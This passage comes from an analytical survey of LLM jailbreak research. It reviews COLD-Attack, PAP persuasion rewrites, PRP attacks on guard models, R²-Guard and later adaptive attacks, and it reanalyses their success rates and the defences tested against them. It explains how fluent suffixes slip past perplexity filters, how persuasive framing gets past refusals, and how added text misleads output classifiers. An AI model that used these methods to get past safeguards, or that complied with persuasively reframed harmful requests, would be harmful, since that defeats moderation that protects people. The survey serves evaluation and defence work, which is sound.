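Guo and colleagues tested COLD-Attack's continuations on four open chat models with about seven billion parameters each, using 50 AdvBench requests chosen to cover many topics with few duplicates. They compared the continuations with GCG and two other attacks, both called AutoDAN. AutoDAN-Zhu builds a readable suffix one token at a time, while AutoDAN-Liu starts from human-written jailbreaks and varies them with a genetic algorithm. GPT-4 judged whether each answer carried out the harmful request.

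| Attack success rate | Vicuna | Guanaco | Mistral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 30% | 26% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 92% | 84% | 42% | 68% |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | 84% | 80% | 84% | 68% |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 92% | 94% | not tested | 66% |
| COLD-Attack | 86% | 84% | 90% | 66% |

With 50 requests, each one accounts for two percentage points, so most of the differences between the attacks are too small to matter. The exception is GCG's 42% on Mistral. Guo and colleagues also scored the answers by checking for refusal phrases, and by that measure GCG succeeded on Mistral every time. Their version of GCG stopped searching as soon as an answer contained none of the listed phrases, so it was optimised against the same list later used to score it. COLD-Attack's two scores on Mistral were much closer, at 92% and 90%.

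The perplexities differ far more. Guo and colleagues computed them all with Vicuna-7B.

| Perplexity | Vicuna | Guanaco | Mistral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 822 | 407 | 814 | 5,740 |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | 33 | 50 | 80 | 152 |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 15 | 15 | not tested | 102 |
| COLD-Attack | 33 | 31 | 26 | 25 |

COLD-Attack was also faster than GCG. On one graphics processor, it took 15 to 28 minutes per request, compared with 2.6 to 3.9 hours for GCG. AutoDAN-Liu took 20 to 27 minutes, and AutoDAN-Zhu took nearly six hours on the two models with reported times. GCG is slow because it runs the target model on a large batch of candidate strings at every step, whereas COLD-Attack produces words only once, at the end.

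The other two forms worked about as well. COLD-Attack's paraphrases succeeded in 74% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Requests reworded by GPT-4 succeeded in at most 24% of cases, and in 4% on Llama 2, so rewording alone doesn't explain the result. Passages placed between a request and a second instruction succeeded in at least 80% of cases on every model, although on Llama 2 only about two thirds of the answers also followed the second instruction.

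Several features of the experiment favoured COLD-Attack. For each request, the program generated eight texts, and GPT-4 picked the answer that complied most fully. AutoDAN-Zhu, the other fluent attack that searches from scratch, also had eight candidates, but GCG had one. GPT-4 was also the final judge, so any answer it mistook for a harmful one was likely to be both picked and counted. A fair baseline would give the plain request eight tries as well. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses this kind of design, comparing attacks at different numbers of attempts and having the target models answer unchanged requests repeatedly.

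Guo and colleagues also left out the system prompt, a standing instruction that developers place before a conversation, often telling the model to be helpful and safe. After the conference accepted the paper, users of the code reported that this mattered, and the team reran the attack with system prompts. Its success rate fell from 66% to 38% on Llama 2 and from 90% to 64% on Mistral, but stayed about the same on Vicuna. The drops likely happened because the attack's energies compete. GCG pushed the loss for the agreeing sentence very low even with a system prompt, while COLD-Attack, which also had to keep its text fluent, left that loss much higher. Guo and colleagues concluded that their attack could often work without a very low loss, but less often when the model had a system prompt.

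On all 520 AdvBench requests, success rates measured with the GPT-4 judge were between 67% and 93%, close to those from the sample of 50. The rates were lower on three larger models with 13 billion parameters each, at between 52% and 62%.

### Why fluency defeats one kind of filter

A perplexity filter can block only text that is less probable than ordinary writing. Guo and colleagues report that some of the plain requests in AdvBench have perplexities above 100, while COLD-Attack's prompts have perplexities between 25 and 33 under the same model. Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among the AdvBench requests, which would let COLD-Attack's typical prompt through easily. A threshold low enough to stop that prompt would also block many harmless messages.

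The prompts' fluency seems to carry over to models other than the one that produced them. Texts made on Mistral had a perplexity of 26 when measured with Vicuna, lower than the 33 for texts made on Vicuna itself, even though Mistral comes from a different company and has its own vocabulary.

The experiments of 2023 had left open whether a better search than GCG's could find text that is both fluent and effective. Guo and colleagues ran GCG with a penalty for perplexity. On Llama 2, the penalty lowered perplexity from 5,740 to 1,142, still far from natural, and cut the success rate from 68% to 28%. COLD-Attack reached a perplexity of 25 with a success rate of 66%. The trade-off between fluency and success was therefore largely due to GCG's search method, at least for target models without a system prompt.

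Fluency offers no comparable advantage against a classifier that judges text by its meaning. COLD-Attack's energy, like GCG's loss, has no term for a guard model's label. The continuation and the in-between passage leave the harmful request visible, and the paraphrase is supposed to preserve its meaning. Natural text may even be easier to classify, because it resembles the classifier's training data. Guo and colleagues conjectured that less natural sentences get past Llama Guard more easily, and they recommended Llama Guard as one safeguard against misuse of their attack.

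A fluent passage could still lead such a classifier to rate the whole prompt as less harmful, by making the request look like part of a report, a story or a warning. The energy function has no term for this, so it would happen only when wording that works on the target model also happens to work on the classifier. As with GCG, an attacker with white-box access to the classifier could optimise for this directly, by adding an energy term for the label "safe".

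### An independent run

Chu and colleagues ran the continuation form on five open models without any moderation classifier. The attack success rates were 50%, 50%, 45%, 41% and 40%, an average of 45%. That is well below the original figures, but the more important comparison is with the questions alone. The study's average of 41% for unmodified questions covers eight models, three of which played no part in the direct COLD-Attack runs, so the proper baseline comes from the same five models. There, the rates for unmodified questions were 52%, 38%, 31%, 39% and 39%:

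(52 + 38 + 31 + 39 + 39) / 5 = 39.8%

The attack therefore added about 5 percentage points on average. It added 12 and 14 points on two models. On the other three, the change was between −2 and +2 points, or at most about three questions out of 160.

In the original experiment, the attack added between 56 and 86 points. Chat models refuse most AdvBench requests but answered many of Chu and colleagues' questions without any attack, which left fewer refusals to overcome. Dividing the gain by the share of questions that failed without the attack corrects for this. The result is 9% for the five models, or (45.2 − 39.8) / (100 − 39.8), and between 65% and 90% for the four models in the original paper, so the choice of questions explains only a small part of the difference between the two experiments.

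The number of tries could explain much more. If an attack overcomes a refusal 9% of the time, eight independent tries will succeed at least once 53% of the time. Real tries aren't independent, because some requests are much harder than others, so the effect would be smaller. Chu and colleagues also ran the search for only a quarter as many steps as the original, which may have left it unfinished. The judges differed too. A judge that accepts vague or partial answers raises the baseline as well as the attack's rate, which can hide a real improvement in how useful the answers are.

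A small average gain can also hide larger effects in both directions. A suffix may turn some refusals into answers while distracting the model from questions it would otherwise have answered. Averages can't separate these two effects. Doing so would require comparing each question's answers with and without the suffix.

The transfer results suggest that distraction does happen. When Chu and colleagues sent COLD-Attack prompts to models other than the ones they were made on, an average of 30% drew harmful answers, compared with 39% of the plain questions. Guo and colleagues had reported a similar rate for transfer to GPT-4, between 30% and 36%, but that was a large gain because only 6% of their plain requests had worked. On GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded 16% to 32% of the time and the plain requests 2%.

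## PAP: harmful requests rewritten as persuasion

PAP uses a second language model to rewrite a harmful request as the kind of appeal one person might make to another, and it needs no gradients. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier attacks treated chat models as algorithms or instruction followers, but that because these models learn from human writing, ordinary persuasion might also work on them. A Reddit user had already got a chatbot to give dangerous instructions by telling it a sentimental story about a grandmother.

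### The taxonomy and the rewriting model

Zeng and colleagues compiled a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. Some techniques rely on reasons, such as evidence or a logical argument, and some on the credibility of an expert, an institution or a friend's experience. Others appeal to feelings, social norms, loyalty or a shortage of time. Zeng and colleagues class 31 techniques as ethical and nine, including threats and false promises, as unethical. Each entry has a definition and an example of persuading someone to stop smoking.

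The rewriting model receives a harmful request and the name of one technique. Ordinary chat models were unreliable rewriters because their safety training sometimes made them refuse or change the request. In one case, GPT-4 turned a question about self-harm into a question about coping with painful feelings. Zeng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting, and did not release the model publicly.

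Three annotators checked 240 rewrites and found that 92.9% used the assigned technique correctly. At most 10% overlapped with older methods such as role-play or an imaginary setting. The annotators were also meant to check whether each rewrite kept the original harmful intent, but the published results include no separate figure for this.

### Techniques and topics

The first experiment tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on 42 requests, three for each of 14 risk categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Each request was rewritten 20 times with each technique, which produced 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

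GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests, but rewrites succeeded in all 14 categories. Logical appeals and appeals to authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats did poorly. Fraud and illegal activity were the most vulnerable categories, while hate, harassment and violence were more resistant. Zeng and colleagues suggested that existing guidelines define hateful language more clearly than suspicious questions about fraud.

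The best technique depended on the topic. Logical appeals worked well on requests for unauthorised legal advice but less well on political campaigning, while the reverse was true of appeals to negative emotions. A defence that blocked a few techniques would therefore not stop the others. The rankings are rough because each combination of technique and category rests on 60 prompts based on only three requests, so one unusually easy request could make a whole category look vulnerable.

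### The 92% success rate

The second experiment used 50 AdvBench requests with little duplication, and a rewriting model retrained on prompts that had succeeded in the first. For each request, the program tried the 40 techniques one after another, each in a new conversation, until GPT-4 gave an answer the top score. One pass through the techniques counted as one "trial", and each request got up to ten, so a success rate "in 10 trials" allows up to 400 prompts per request.

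| Target model | Up to 120 prompts | Up to 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% |

If every prompt had the same chance of success and the tries were independent, a chance of 0.63% per prompt would be enough for a 92% success rate in 400 tries:

1 − (1 − 0.0063)^400 ≈ 0.92

Real tries aren't independent, but the calculation shows how little the headline figure reveals about a single persuasive prompt.

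Repeating a request can produce a harmful answer even without persuasion. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Llama 2 answered each of 50 unaltered AdvBench requests 100 times. A Qwen3 judge using StrongREJECT's criteria found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. With one answer per request, the same judge found no harmful answers. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often the plain requests would succeed in 400 tries.

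A long search also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly gave the top score to 1% of failed answers, 400 failures would produce at least one false success about 98% of the time, assuming independent errors. Claude 1 and Claude 2 had no successes after up to 6,000 prompts, so the judge can't have often given failed answers the top score. However, if Claude mostly refused outright, its answers would have been easier to score than evasive or partly helpful ones.

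The sources also disagree about what the judge was given. Zeng and colleagues write that they assessed answers against the original plain request. *HarmBench* (2024) says the same judge was given the rewritten prompt and the answer, but not the original request. If that description is right, a rewrite that changed the request to a different harmful one could still count as a success.

Zeng and colleagues attributed Claude's resistance partly to its training on feedback from an AI model. But *HarmBench* notes that the service through which researchers reached Claude included filters they couldn't turn off, so some of the resistance may have come from a moderation filter rather than from Claude itself.

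The PAP paper also concludes that stronger models may be more vulnerable to persuasion, because the attack succeeded sooner on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. After 120 prompts, however, it had succeeded on one more request out of 50 with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and after 400 prompts, on one fewer. These differences are too small to support the conclusion.

The comparison with other attacks is similarly uncertain. With up to 120 prompts, PAP beat PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt after seeing the target model's answers. PAIR succeeded on 30% of requests with Llama 2, 42% with GPT-3.5 and 54% with GPT-4. GCG succeeded on 16% of requests with Llama 2, far below the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for a universal suffix on the same model. The stricter judge may explain part of that gap.

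### Later runs without a classifier

*HarmBench* tested PAP within weeks of its publication, on the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found much lower rates. These are its results for 200 standard requests, which come without extra context and don't involve copyright:

| Target model | Plain request | PAP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 10.8% |
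| Average of all models tested | 23.9% | 13.9% |

PAP did worse on average than sending the plain request. The gap was largest on models with little safety training. Zephyr 7B, for example, complied with 83% of plain requests but only 31% of persuasive ones, probably because the rewording removed some of the harmful content.

The number of tries explains much of the difference from the original paper. *HarmBench* used only the five techniques that had looked best, and its PAP rates appear to be averages over individual prompts. If it had counted a request as a success when any of its five prompts worked, every rate over 200 requests would be a multiple of 0.5%, and 0.7% and 10.8% aren't. Counting that way would raise the rate to at most 54% on either GPT model and 3.5% on Llama 2. But a 0.7% chance per prompt would give a 94% success rate over 400 independent tries, so the two results for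 Llama 2, 0.7% and 92%, could both be right.

*HarmBench* also used a different rewriting model, because Zeng and colleagues had withheld theirs. The team prompted Mixtral, an open model, without fine-tuning it on earlier successes, so its rewrites may have been weaker. The two studies also judged success differently. *HarmBench* counts a clear attempt at the harmful task even if the result contains errors, but doesn't count an answer that only discusses the task.

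*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the choice of judge alone can affect the results. It used Qwen3-30B to rewrite the 50 AdvBench requests with five techniques and allowed five attempts per request.

| Target model | No refusal phrase | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26% | 0% | 22% |
| Vicuna 7B | 92% | 18% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68% | 2% | 36% |

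The fine-tuned classifier was trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, whereas the Qwen3 judge again applied StrongREJECT's criteria. PAP averaged 6.7% under the classifier and 52.7% under the Qwen3 judge, where it ranked highest of eight attacks. Neither figure is clearly correct, because the experiment did not compare either judge with human labels. The higher figure has another weakness, because Qwen3-30B both rewrote the requests and judged the answers.

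Even under the more generous judge, five persuasive prompts per request succeeded on Llama 2 only 22% of the time, compared with 0% for a single plain request and 50% for plain requests repeated 100 times.

The later result most favourable to PAP is in *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025). They ran several attacks on four small open models and reused the resulting prompts on ten other models, including newer and larger ones. PAP prompts succeeded 69.9% of the time on average, against 18.4% for the plain requests and 48.6% to 52.4% for three other attacks. The 69.9% is an average over prompts, so it isn't inflated by counting several tries as a success when any one of them works.

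The requests were the same 200 that *HarmBench* used, so the gap between 69.9% and 13.9% is striking, but Zhang and colleagues used different target models and a different judge. Their PAP prompts covered only 98.5% of the requests, which suggests some selection before the final test. If that selection favoured prompts that had already worked on a small model, the rate would not show how well a typical rewrite works.

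By contrast, *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025) tested five techniques separately and found that all performed poorly on strongly guarded models. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) counts an attack as successful if any persuasive version of the request works, so its success rates, like those in the original paper, depend on how many versions it tries.

### What a moderation classifier receives

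A PAP prompt contains no string of odd tokens. Zeng and colleagues left perplexity filters out of their defence tests because their prompts were coherent and had low perplexity. A defender also has no added passage to cut off, as they would with a GCG prompt or COLD-Attack's continuation form, because the persuasion runs through the whole request. PAP prompts follow no fixed template, so a detector that has learned to recognise well-known jailbreak texts has little to match.

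An input filter has to judge a PAP prompt by its meaning, because it receives a rewritten request, often surrounded by sentences about research, public safety or education. Genuine researchers and teachers also explain why they are asking, so a classifier trained on blunt requests may treat a stated purpose as evidence that the question is legitimate, and often it will be right.

An output filter can check the answer for harmful instructions. But the model may repeat the user's framing and present the material as a warning or a lesson, so the filter must detect whether the content is dangerous despite that framing.

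### When the frame changes the request

Some persuasive rewrites ask for something less harmful than the original request. One published example starts as a request for help defrauding old people. The rewrite asks how a familiar type of fraud usually works so that people can protect themselves, and GPT-3.5 replied with a general description much like a consumer warning. Zeng and colleagues present this as a successful jailbreak, but it would be reasonable for a classifier to label the exchange safe.

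In another example, the user claims an academic purpose and asks GPT-4 for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour, and GPT-4 wrote it. The stated purpose doesn't make the post less harmful, because anyone could publish it as it stands. A useful test is to compare the answers that the rewritten request and the plain request would get. A rewrite that asks for the same finished product is just as harmful. If it asks for an explanation instead of instructions, the answer may be less harmful, depending on how much practical detail it contains.

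Whether a request is harmful can also depend on who sends it. Zeng and colleagues note that a police officer might need detailed information about drug smuggling to prevent it, while a smuggler could use the same information to commit a crime. A classifier can't verify either person's account, so it can only apply a policy about who is likely to ask and how much damage an answer could do.

The *HarmBench* team tried to avoid this problem by removing or changing requests that many people might make for good reasons. To check how much a chat model's answer would add to what is already available, one team member searched Google for 20 requests drawn at random from AdvBench and found the material for half of them. A chat model that answers those requests may give an attacker little that is new, though that doesn't make the requests harmless.

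Judges disagree about such cases as well. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 49 chat models with 19 attacks and had three language models judge the answers under identical instructions. The judges agreed only moderately, and more on sexual content and harassment than on hacking and economic harm, where it is harder to separate useful explanation from assistance with a crime. PAP wasn't among the attacks, but it did best on fraud and illegal activity, which raise the same difficulty.

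Uncertain labels affect the bypass rate. Suppose an attacker rewrites 100 harmful requests and 20 of them become harmless questions of the kind an encyclopedia covers. A perfect input filter would pass those 20 and block the other 80, but a researcher who gives every rewrite its original request's label would record a bypass rate of 20%. Relabelling the rewrites would correct this error, but annotators would still disagree about some of them.

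### Defences tested in the original paper

Zeng and colleagues tested seven existing defences on the prompts from their second experiment. Five made random changes to the prompt or asked a model to assess its own answer. On GPT-4, the attack's success rate was 92% without a defence and stayed at 80% or higher with each of these five. Random changes can break a GCG suffix, which depends on exact tokens, but a persuasive paragraph keeps its meaning when a few characters change. The self-assessment method, RAIN, is the closest of the seven to an output filter. It labels an answer harmful or harmless without seeing the request, and it reduced the success rate to 60% on Llama 2 but only to 88% on GPT-4.

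The other two defences did better. One has a model paraphrase the prompt, and the other, retokenisation, splits the prompt's words into unusual pieces. Zeng and colleagues then designed three defences specifically for PAP. One adds a system prompt telling the target model to resist persuasion. The other two summarise the user's message and pass only its central question to the target model. One of these uses ordinary GPT-4 to write the summary, and the other uses a version of GPT-3.5 that Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned for the task.

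| Defence | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrasing | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Retokenisation | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| System prompt | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| GPT-4 summary | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Fine-tuned summary | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The usefulness score comes from MT-Bench, a test of how well a model handles ordinary requests. The fine-tuned summariser stopped nearly all PAP attacks but lowered GPT-4's score by more than two points, presumably because a summary leaves out details that matter in an honest request. The system prompt barely lowered the score, but more than a third of the harmful requests still got through on GPT-4.

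These defences also worked against other attacks. The system prompt reduced GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 86% to 0%, and PAIR's from 42% to 0%. With the fine-tuned summariser, neither attack's success rate exceeded 8% on any of the three models. Claude 2, which had resisted PAP, complied with 376 of 3,850 prompts based on handwritten jailbreaks, and the summariser stopped all 376.

Zeng and colleagues took this as a sign that all jailbreaks, including GCG's gibberish, may be forms of persuasion. A simpler explanation for the summariser's success is that it removes whatever surrounds the central request, so it would strip out a meaningless suffix as readily as an emotional appeal, even if the two affect the model in different ways. The system prompt also describes the model as knowing right from wrong, which could make it more cautious about any harmful request.

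The summariser's result suggests that the harmful request can usually be recovered from a PAP prompt. If so, a moderation classifier might do better with the summary than with the full prompt, although Zeng and colleagues tested summaries only on target models. They also used prompts created before the defences were in place, and trained the summariser on rewrites from the same collection used to train the attack's rewriting model. An attacker who knew about the summariser could look for requests that still seemed harmless after summarising, and the 2% success rate doesn't measure how well the summariser would resist that.

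## PRP and other attacks aimed at the classifier

GCG, COLD-Attack and PAP get past moderation classifiers only as a side effect, while *PRP* attacks the classifier itself. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues released the paper in February 2024 and published it that August at ACL, a conference on language processing.

### How an output filter can be misled

An attacker can't write directly to an output filter, as they can to an input filter, but they can use the prompt to influence the answer that the filter checks. PRP exploits the way a guard model labels that answer. The label is only the guard model's most probable next word after the text it has just read, so other text in the answer can change the label while the harmful material stays readable.

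An attacker can't get the same result simply by adding the guard model's score to GCG's loss, because GCG needs a gradient from the score back to the prompt. The guard model scores a finished answer, which the target model wrote by picking one token after another, and no gradient passes through those picks. Mangaokar and colleagues therefore treated misleading the guard model and influencing the answer as separate problems. The solutions can conflict, because text that misleads the guard model more reliably tends to be harder to get into the answer intact.

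PRP also needs an existing jailbreak to overcome the target model's refusal. For example, the GCG prompts tested on Llama 2 70B came from other models and never worked on it, even without a guard model. Adding PRP raised their success rate to only 1% or 2%.

### What PRP added to PAP

In the hardest test, the attackers had no access to the guard model. They prepared the misleading text on open models and hoped it would also work on the guard model. One of the guard models was GPT-3.5, prompted to classify whether a text was harmful.

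| Target model | PAP, no guard model | PAP, GPT-3.5 as guard | PAP with PRP, GPT-3.5 as guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 66% | 0% | 80% |
| Vicuna 33B | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Guanaco 13B | 84% | 4% | 84% |

The attack success rates are all even percentages, which fits the 50 requests in the main PAP experiment. Even with so few requests, chance can't explain the differences. No successes in 50 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and 40 successes with a true rate as low as 67%.

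PRP raised success less with the other two guard models, because they already let most PAP answers through. With Google's Gemini Pro as the guard, success rose from 46–56% to 74–80%. With Llama 2 70B, it rose from 50–64% to 76–80%.

Before PRP, GPT-3.5 was the strictest guard model. On Vicuna, 88% of PAP prompts succeeded without a guard model, 56% with Gemini Pro and 12% with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 therefore let through about one in seven of the successful answers (12/88), and Gemini Pro let through nearly two thirds (56/88). However, Mangaokar and colleagues measured only attack success, so GPT-3.5 may also have blocked harmless answers more often than the other guard models did.

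On Llama 2 70B, PAP succeeded 66% of the time with no guard model, so even a perfect bypass of the guard model should only restore that rate. Oddly, PRP reached 80%. Mangaokar and colleagues suggest that the material PRP adds to the prompt also makes the target model more likely to answer.

Alternatively, the judge may have overcounted successes. It only checked answers against a list of refusal phrases, so it would record a success whenever the added material led the target model to ramble or change the subject. A similar attack from 2026, evaluated with a stricter judge, did make the target model's answers less useful to the attacker. The 80% may therefore be too high, though it's hard to see how overcounting alone could produce a rise from zero.

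### How far the PRP results reach

Most of the guard models in these tests were ordinary chat models from early 2024 that were given a short instruction. The exception was Llama Guard, which was trained specifically for moderation. Mangaokar and colleagues tested it with three target models that had little or no safety training and would answer most harmful requests without a jailbreak, so the tests measured what a guard model can do when the target model doesn't refuse. With Llama Guard in place, plain requests succeeded between 27% and 48% of the time. PRP succeeded between 82% and 93% of the time when the attackers could at least query Llama Guard, so training a model for moderation was evidently not enough to stop the attack.

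All the guard models, including Llama Guard, received only the target model's answer. Services often give an output filter the prompt as well, and many run an input filter, but the experiments tested neither setup. They also left out classifiers that aren't language models. Apart from the PAP tests, most of the experiments used only 100 prompts from AdvBench.

### Suffixes aimed at chat models and at classifiers

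PRP changes the text that a guard model reads, but it was not designed to compare different optimisation targets. Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, ran an experiment that comes closer to such a comparison. R²-Guard is a moderation classifier that combines scores from several other classifiers using logical rules, such as that instructions for self-harm count as self-harm, and that self-harm is unsafe. The rules let a high score in one category correct a low score in a related one. In one example, they raised a text's probability of being unsafe from 0.48 to 0.65, above the threshold of 0.5.

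Kang and Li added GCG suffixes to AdvBench requests and measured how many of the resulting prompts each classifier detected. They optimised some suffixes against chat models, one set against Llama Guard, and another set against a distilled copy of R²-Guard, a small language model they trained to imitate it. The columns show which model each suffix was aimed at.

| Detection rate | No suffix | Vicuna 7B | Several chat models, first suffix | Several chat models, second suffix | Llama Guard | Copy of R²-Guard |
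|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat-T5 | 54.1% | 45.1% | 39.5% | 26.1% | 27.9% | 38.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.5% | 52.4% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 50.5% |
| Llama Guard | 82.4% | 71.1% | 68.5% | 60.3% | 36.2% | 61.2% |
| Ensemble of these three | 88.3% | 81.2% | 78.2% | 74.4% | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| R²-Guard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.3% |

ToxicChat-T5 is a small classifier for conversations between users and chat models. The ensemble uses the highest of the three classifiers' scores. R²-Guard's figures are for the faster of its two versions, and the other had the same detection rates in this test.

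Optimising suffixes against the classifier was far more effective than relying on accidental evasion. Suffixes aimed at Llama Guard lowered its detection rate by 46 points, compared with 11 to 22 points for suffixes aimed at chat models.

The suffixes affected other classifiers unevenly. OpenAI Moderation lost 12 to 14 points regardless of the suffix's target, so the presence of strange text may have affected it more than the specific text did. ToxicChat-T5 did badly against the suffixes aimed at Llama Guard, but slightly worse against one aimed only at chat models. Combining classifiers helped because the others caught some of what Llama Guard missed. When the suffix for Llama Guard cut that classifier's detection rate to 36.2%, the ensemble still caught 68.8%.

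The comparison between R²-Guard's 97.3% and Llama Guard's 36.2% favors R²-Guard, because Kang and Li attacked Llama Guard directly but attacked R²-Guard only through a copy. A suffix that exploits a mistake in the copy may not work on the original. The test also included no harmless prompts and no target model, so it doesn't measure R²-Guard's false positive rate or any attack success rates.

R²-Guard did worse against attacks that rewrite the request. It detected 58.3% of prompts from PAIR, the repeated-revision method that Zeng and colleagues compared with PAP, and only 36.9% from TAP, a related method that explores several lines of revision. Llama Guard detected 49.1% of the PAIR prompts and 10.1% of the TAP prompts. As with PAP, some of these misses may be correct decisions, because rewriting a request can make it harmless. Kang and Li note that a rewrite might turn a request about grabbing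 a gun into one about grabbing a water gun.

### Later adaptive attacks

Researchers have since beaten many other defences by designing attacks specifically for them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers should test defences against attackers who know how the defence works and spend considerable resources on defeating it. None of the 12 defences they tested this way was robust.

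In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) adapted GCG to attack JBShield, a detector that reads the target model's internal activations. Their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average, whereas the detector's developers had reported 0%.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) used a staged attack on a pipeline with both an input and an output filter. The attack succeeded on 71% of requests, compared with 0% for PAP alone.

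The comparison with PAP uses ClearHarm, a set of requests with no reasonable innocent purpose. Each request got up to 40 PAP rewrites, with or without the staged attack, and counted as a success if any of them worked. An answer counted only if the judge gave it the maximum harmfulness rating. The filters' thresholds were set to refuse 15% of harmless prompts, which McKenzie and colleagues consider impractically high for most services. Thresholds that refused fewer harmless prompts would have made the attacks easier.

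However, the 71% came from the best of four variants, and the others did less well. The staged attack also made the target model's answers worse. With no filters in place, it succeeded less often than plain PAP, so its advantage came entirely from getting past the filters.

### Filters that also read the prompt

McKenzie and colleagues say that an input filter could easily block PRP because the prompt looks suspicious. This is plausible, since PRP puts a lot of unusual material into the prompt and does nothing to hide it. But none of these studies measured whether a filter would stop it, and the staged attack shows that an attacker who expects an input filter can prepare for it.

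A service could instead show the output filter the whole exchange. The prompt would help the filter interpret an ambiguous answer, but it would also let the attacker influence the filter directly. McKenzie and colleagues kept the two filters separate so text that misled the input filter wouldn't automatically reach the output filter.

Their concern seems justified. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that one optimised attack evaded a deployed Anthropic classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the target model, even though the classifier scores the whole exchange. The test had only 25 prompts, all about biology, so 92% means that the classifier blocked two. Still, the result shows that letting a classifier see the prompt is not sufficient protection.

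### Training on attacks

Developers can train a classifier on examples of the attacks it is likely to face. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) did this for another family of attacks on guard models. For attacks of the same general kind that were not in the training data, training cut the success rate from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%.

Kanwat then ran a search that used the trained guard model's scores, and it beat the model on 47 of 50 test items. On 26 of those 47, the search also succeeded with harmless text that didn't use the original attack. Training had largely blocked one method of attack, but about half of the remaining failures came from a more general weakness. The search would have been harder without access to the scores, so 47 out of 50 is close to a worst case. Training had little measurable effect on accuracy with ordinary text, although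 the formal test of whether it reduced accuracy was inconclusive.

A classifier may also recognise the public examples it trained on without learning what they have in common. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that public test prompts had leaked into the training data. The new prompts might also have been harder, but a 57-point gap is large enough to cast doubt on any result from public prompts.

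Changing what a detector measures may work better than adding examples. After breaking JBShield, Derya and Sunar built a replacement that checks the target model's activations in several places instead of one. Their best attack on the replacement succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation, even though they had full knowledge of the defence. However, they designed both the detector and the attack, and JBShield had also looked secure until someone else tested it.

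### Limits on repeated attempts

Adaptive attacks often need many attempts. In *EvoHarmBench* (2026), a program rewrote harmful content in up to 12 rounds, and leading language models acting as moderators missed it 80.3% of the time on average. A service that noticed the repeated attempts could stop the attack before it finished.

Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past a filter and that the filter flags every failure. With 100 independent attempts, an attacker has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once:

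1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

If the service closes the account after three flags, the chance falls to 14%. But an attacker with 20 accounts could make 60 attempts, which would raise the chance back to 95%. A limit on each account therefore works only if the service can also tell that several accounts belong to the same attacker.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that beat the strongest deployed classifiers but triggered many flags in the process. The paper recommends looking for patterns across many requests as well as judging each one alone.

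Such monitoring does little against attackers who do most of their work elsewhere. In PRP's no-access tests, the attackers developed the misleading text on their own copies of open models, where no service could count their attempts. McKenzie and colleagues similarly developed the staged attack against a stand-in pipeline. On the real pipeline, it then needed only the 40 PAP attempts per request and succeeded on 33% of requests.

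### Secrecy

A company can keep its classifier's weights private, prevent outsiders from querying it directly, or hide which classifier it uses. The PRP experiments provide a rough test of how well these measures work, because they include attacks on the Llama 2 70B guard model at all three levels of access. The figures below are averages over three target models.

| Attack success rate with Llama 2 70B as guard | Without PRP | PRP, no access to guard | PRP, queries only | PRP, full access |
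|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP, target models with safety training | 57% | 78% | 80% | 85% |
| Plain requests, target models with little or none | 11% | 60% | 84% | 93% |

The guard model already passed most PAP answers, so keeping it secret made little difference there. Plain requests are a better test of secrecy. Denying attackers all access to the guard model cut their success rate on these requests from 93% to 60%, which is still more than five times the rate without PRP. Keeping only the weights private helped less, since attackers who could query the guard model did nearly as well as those with full access.

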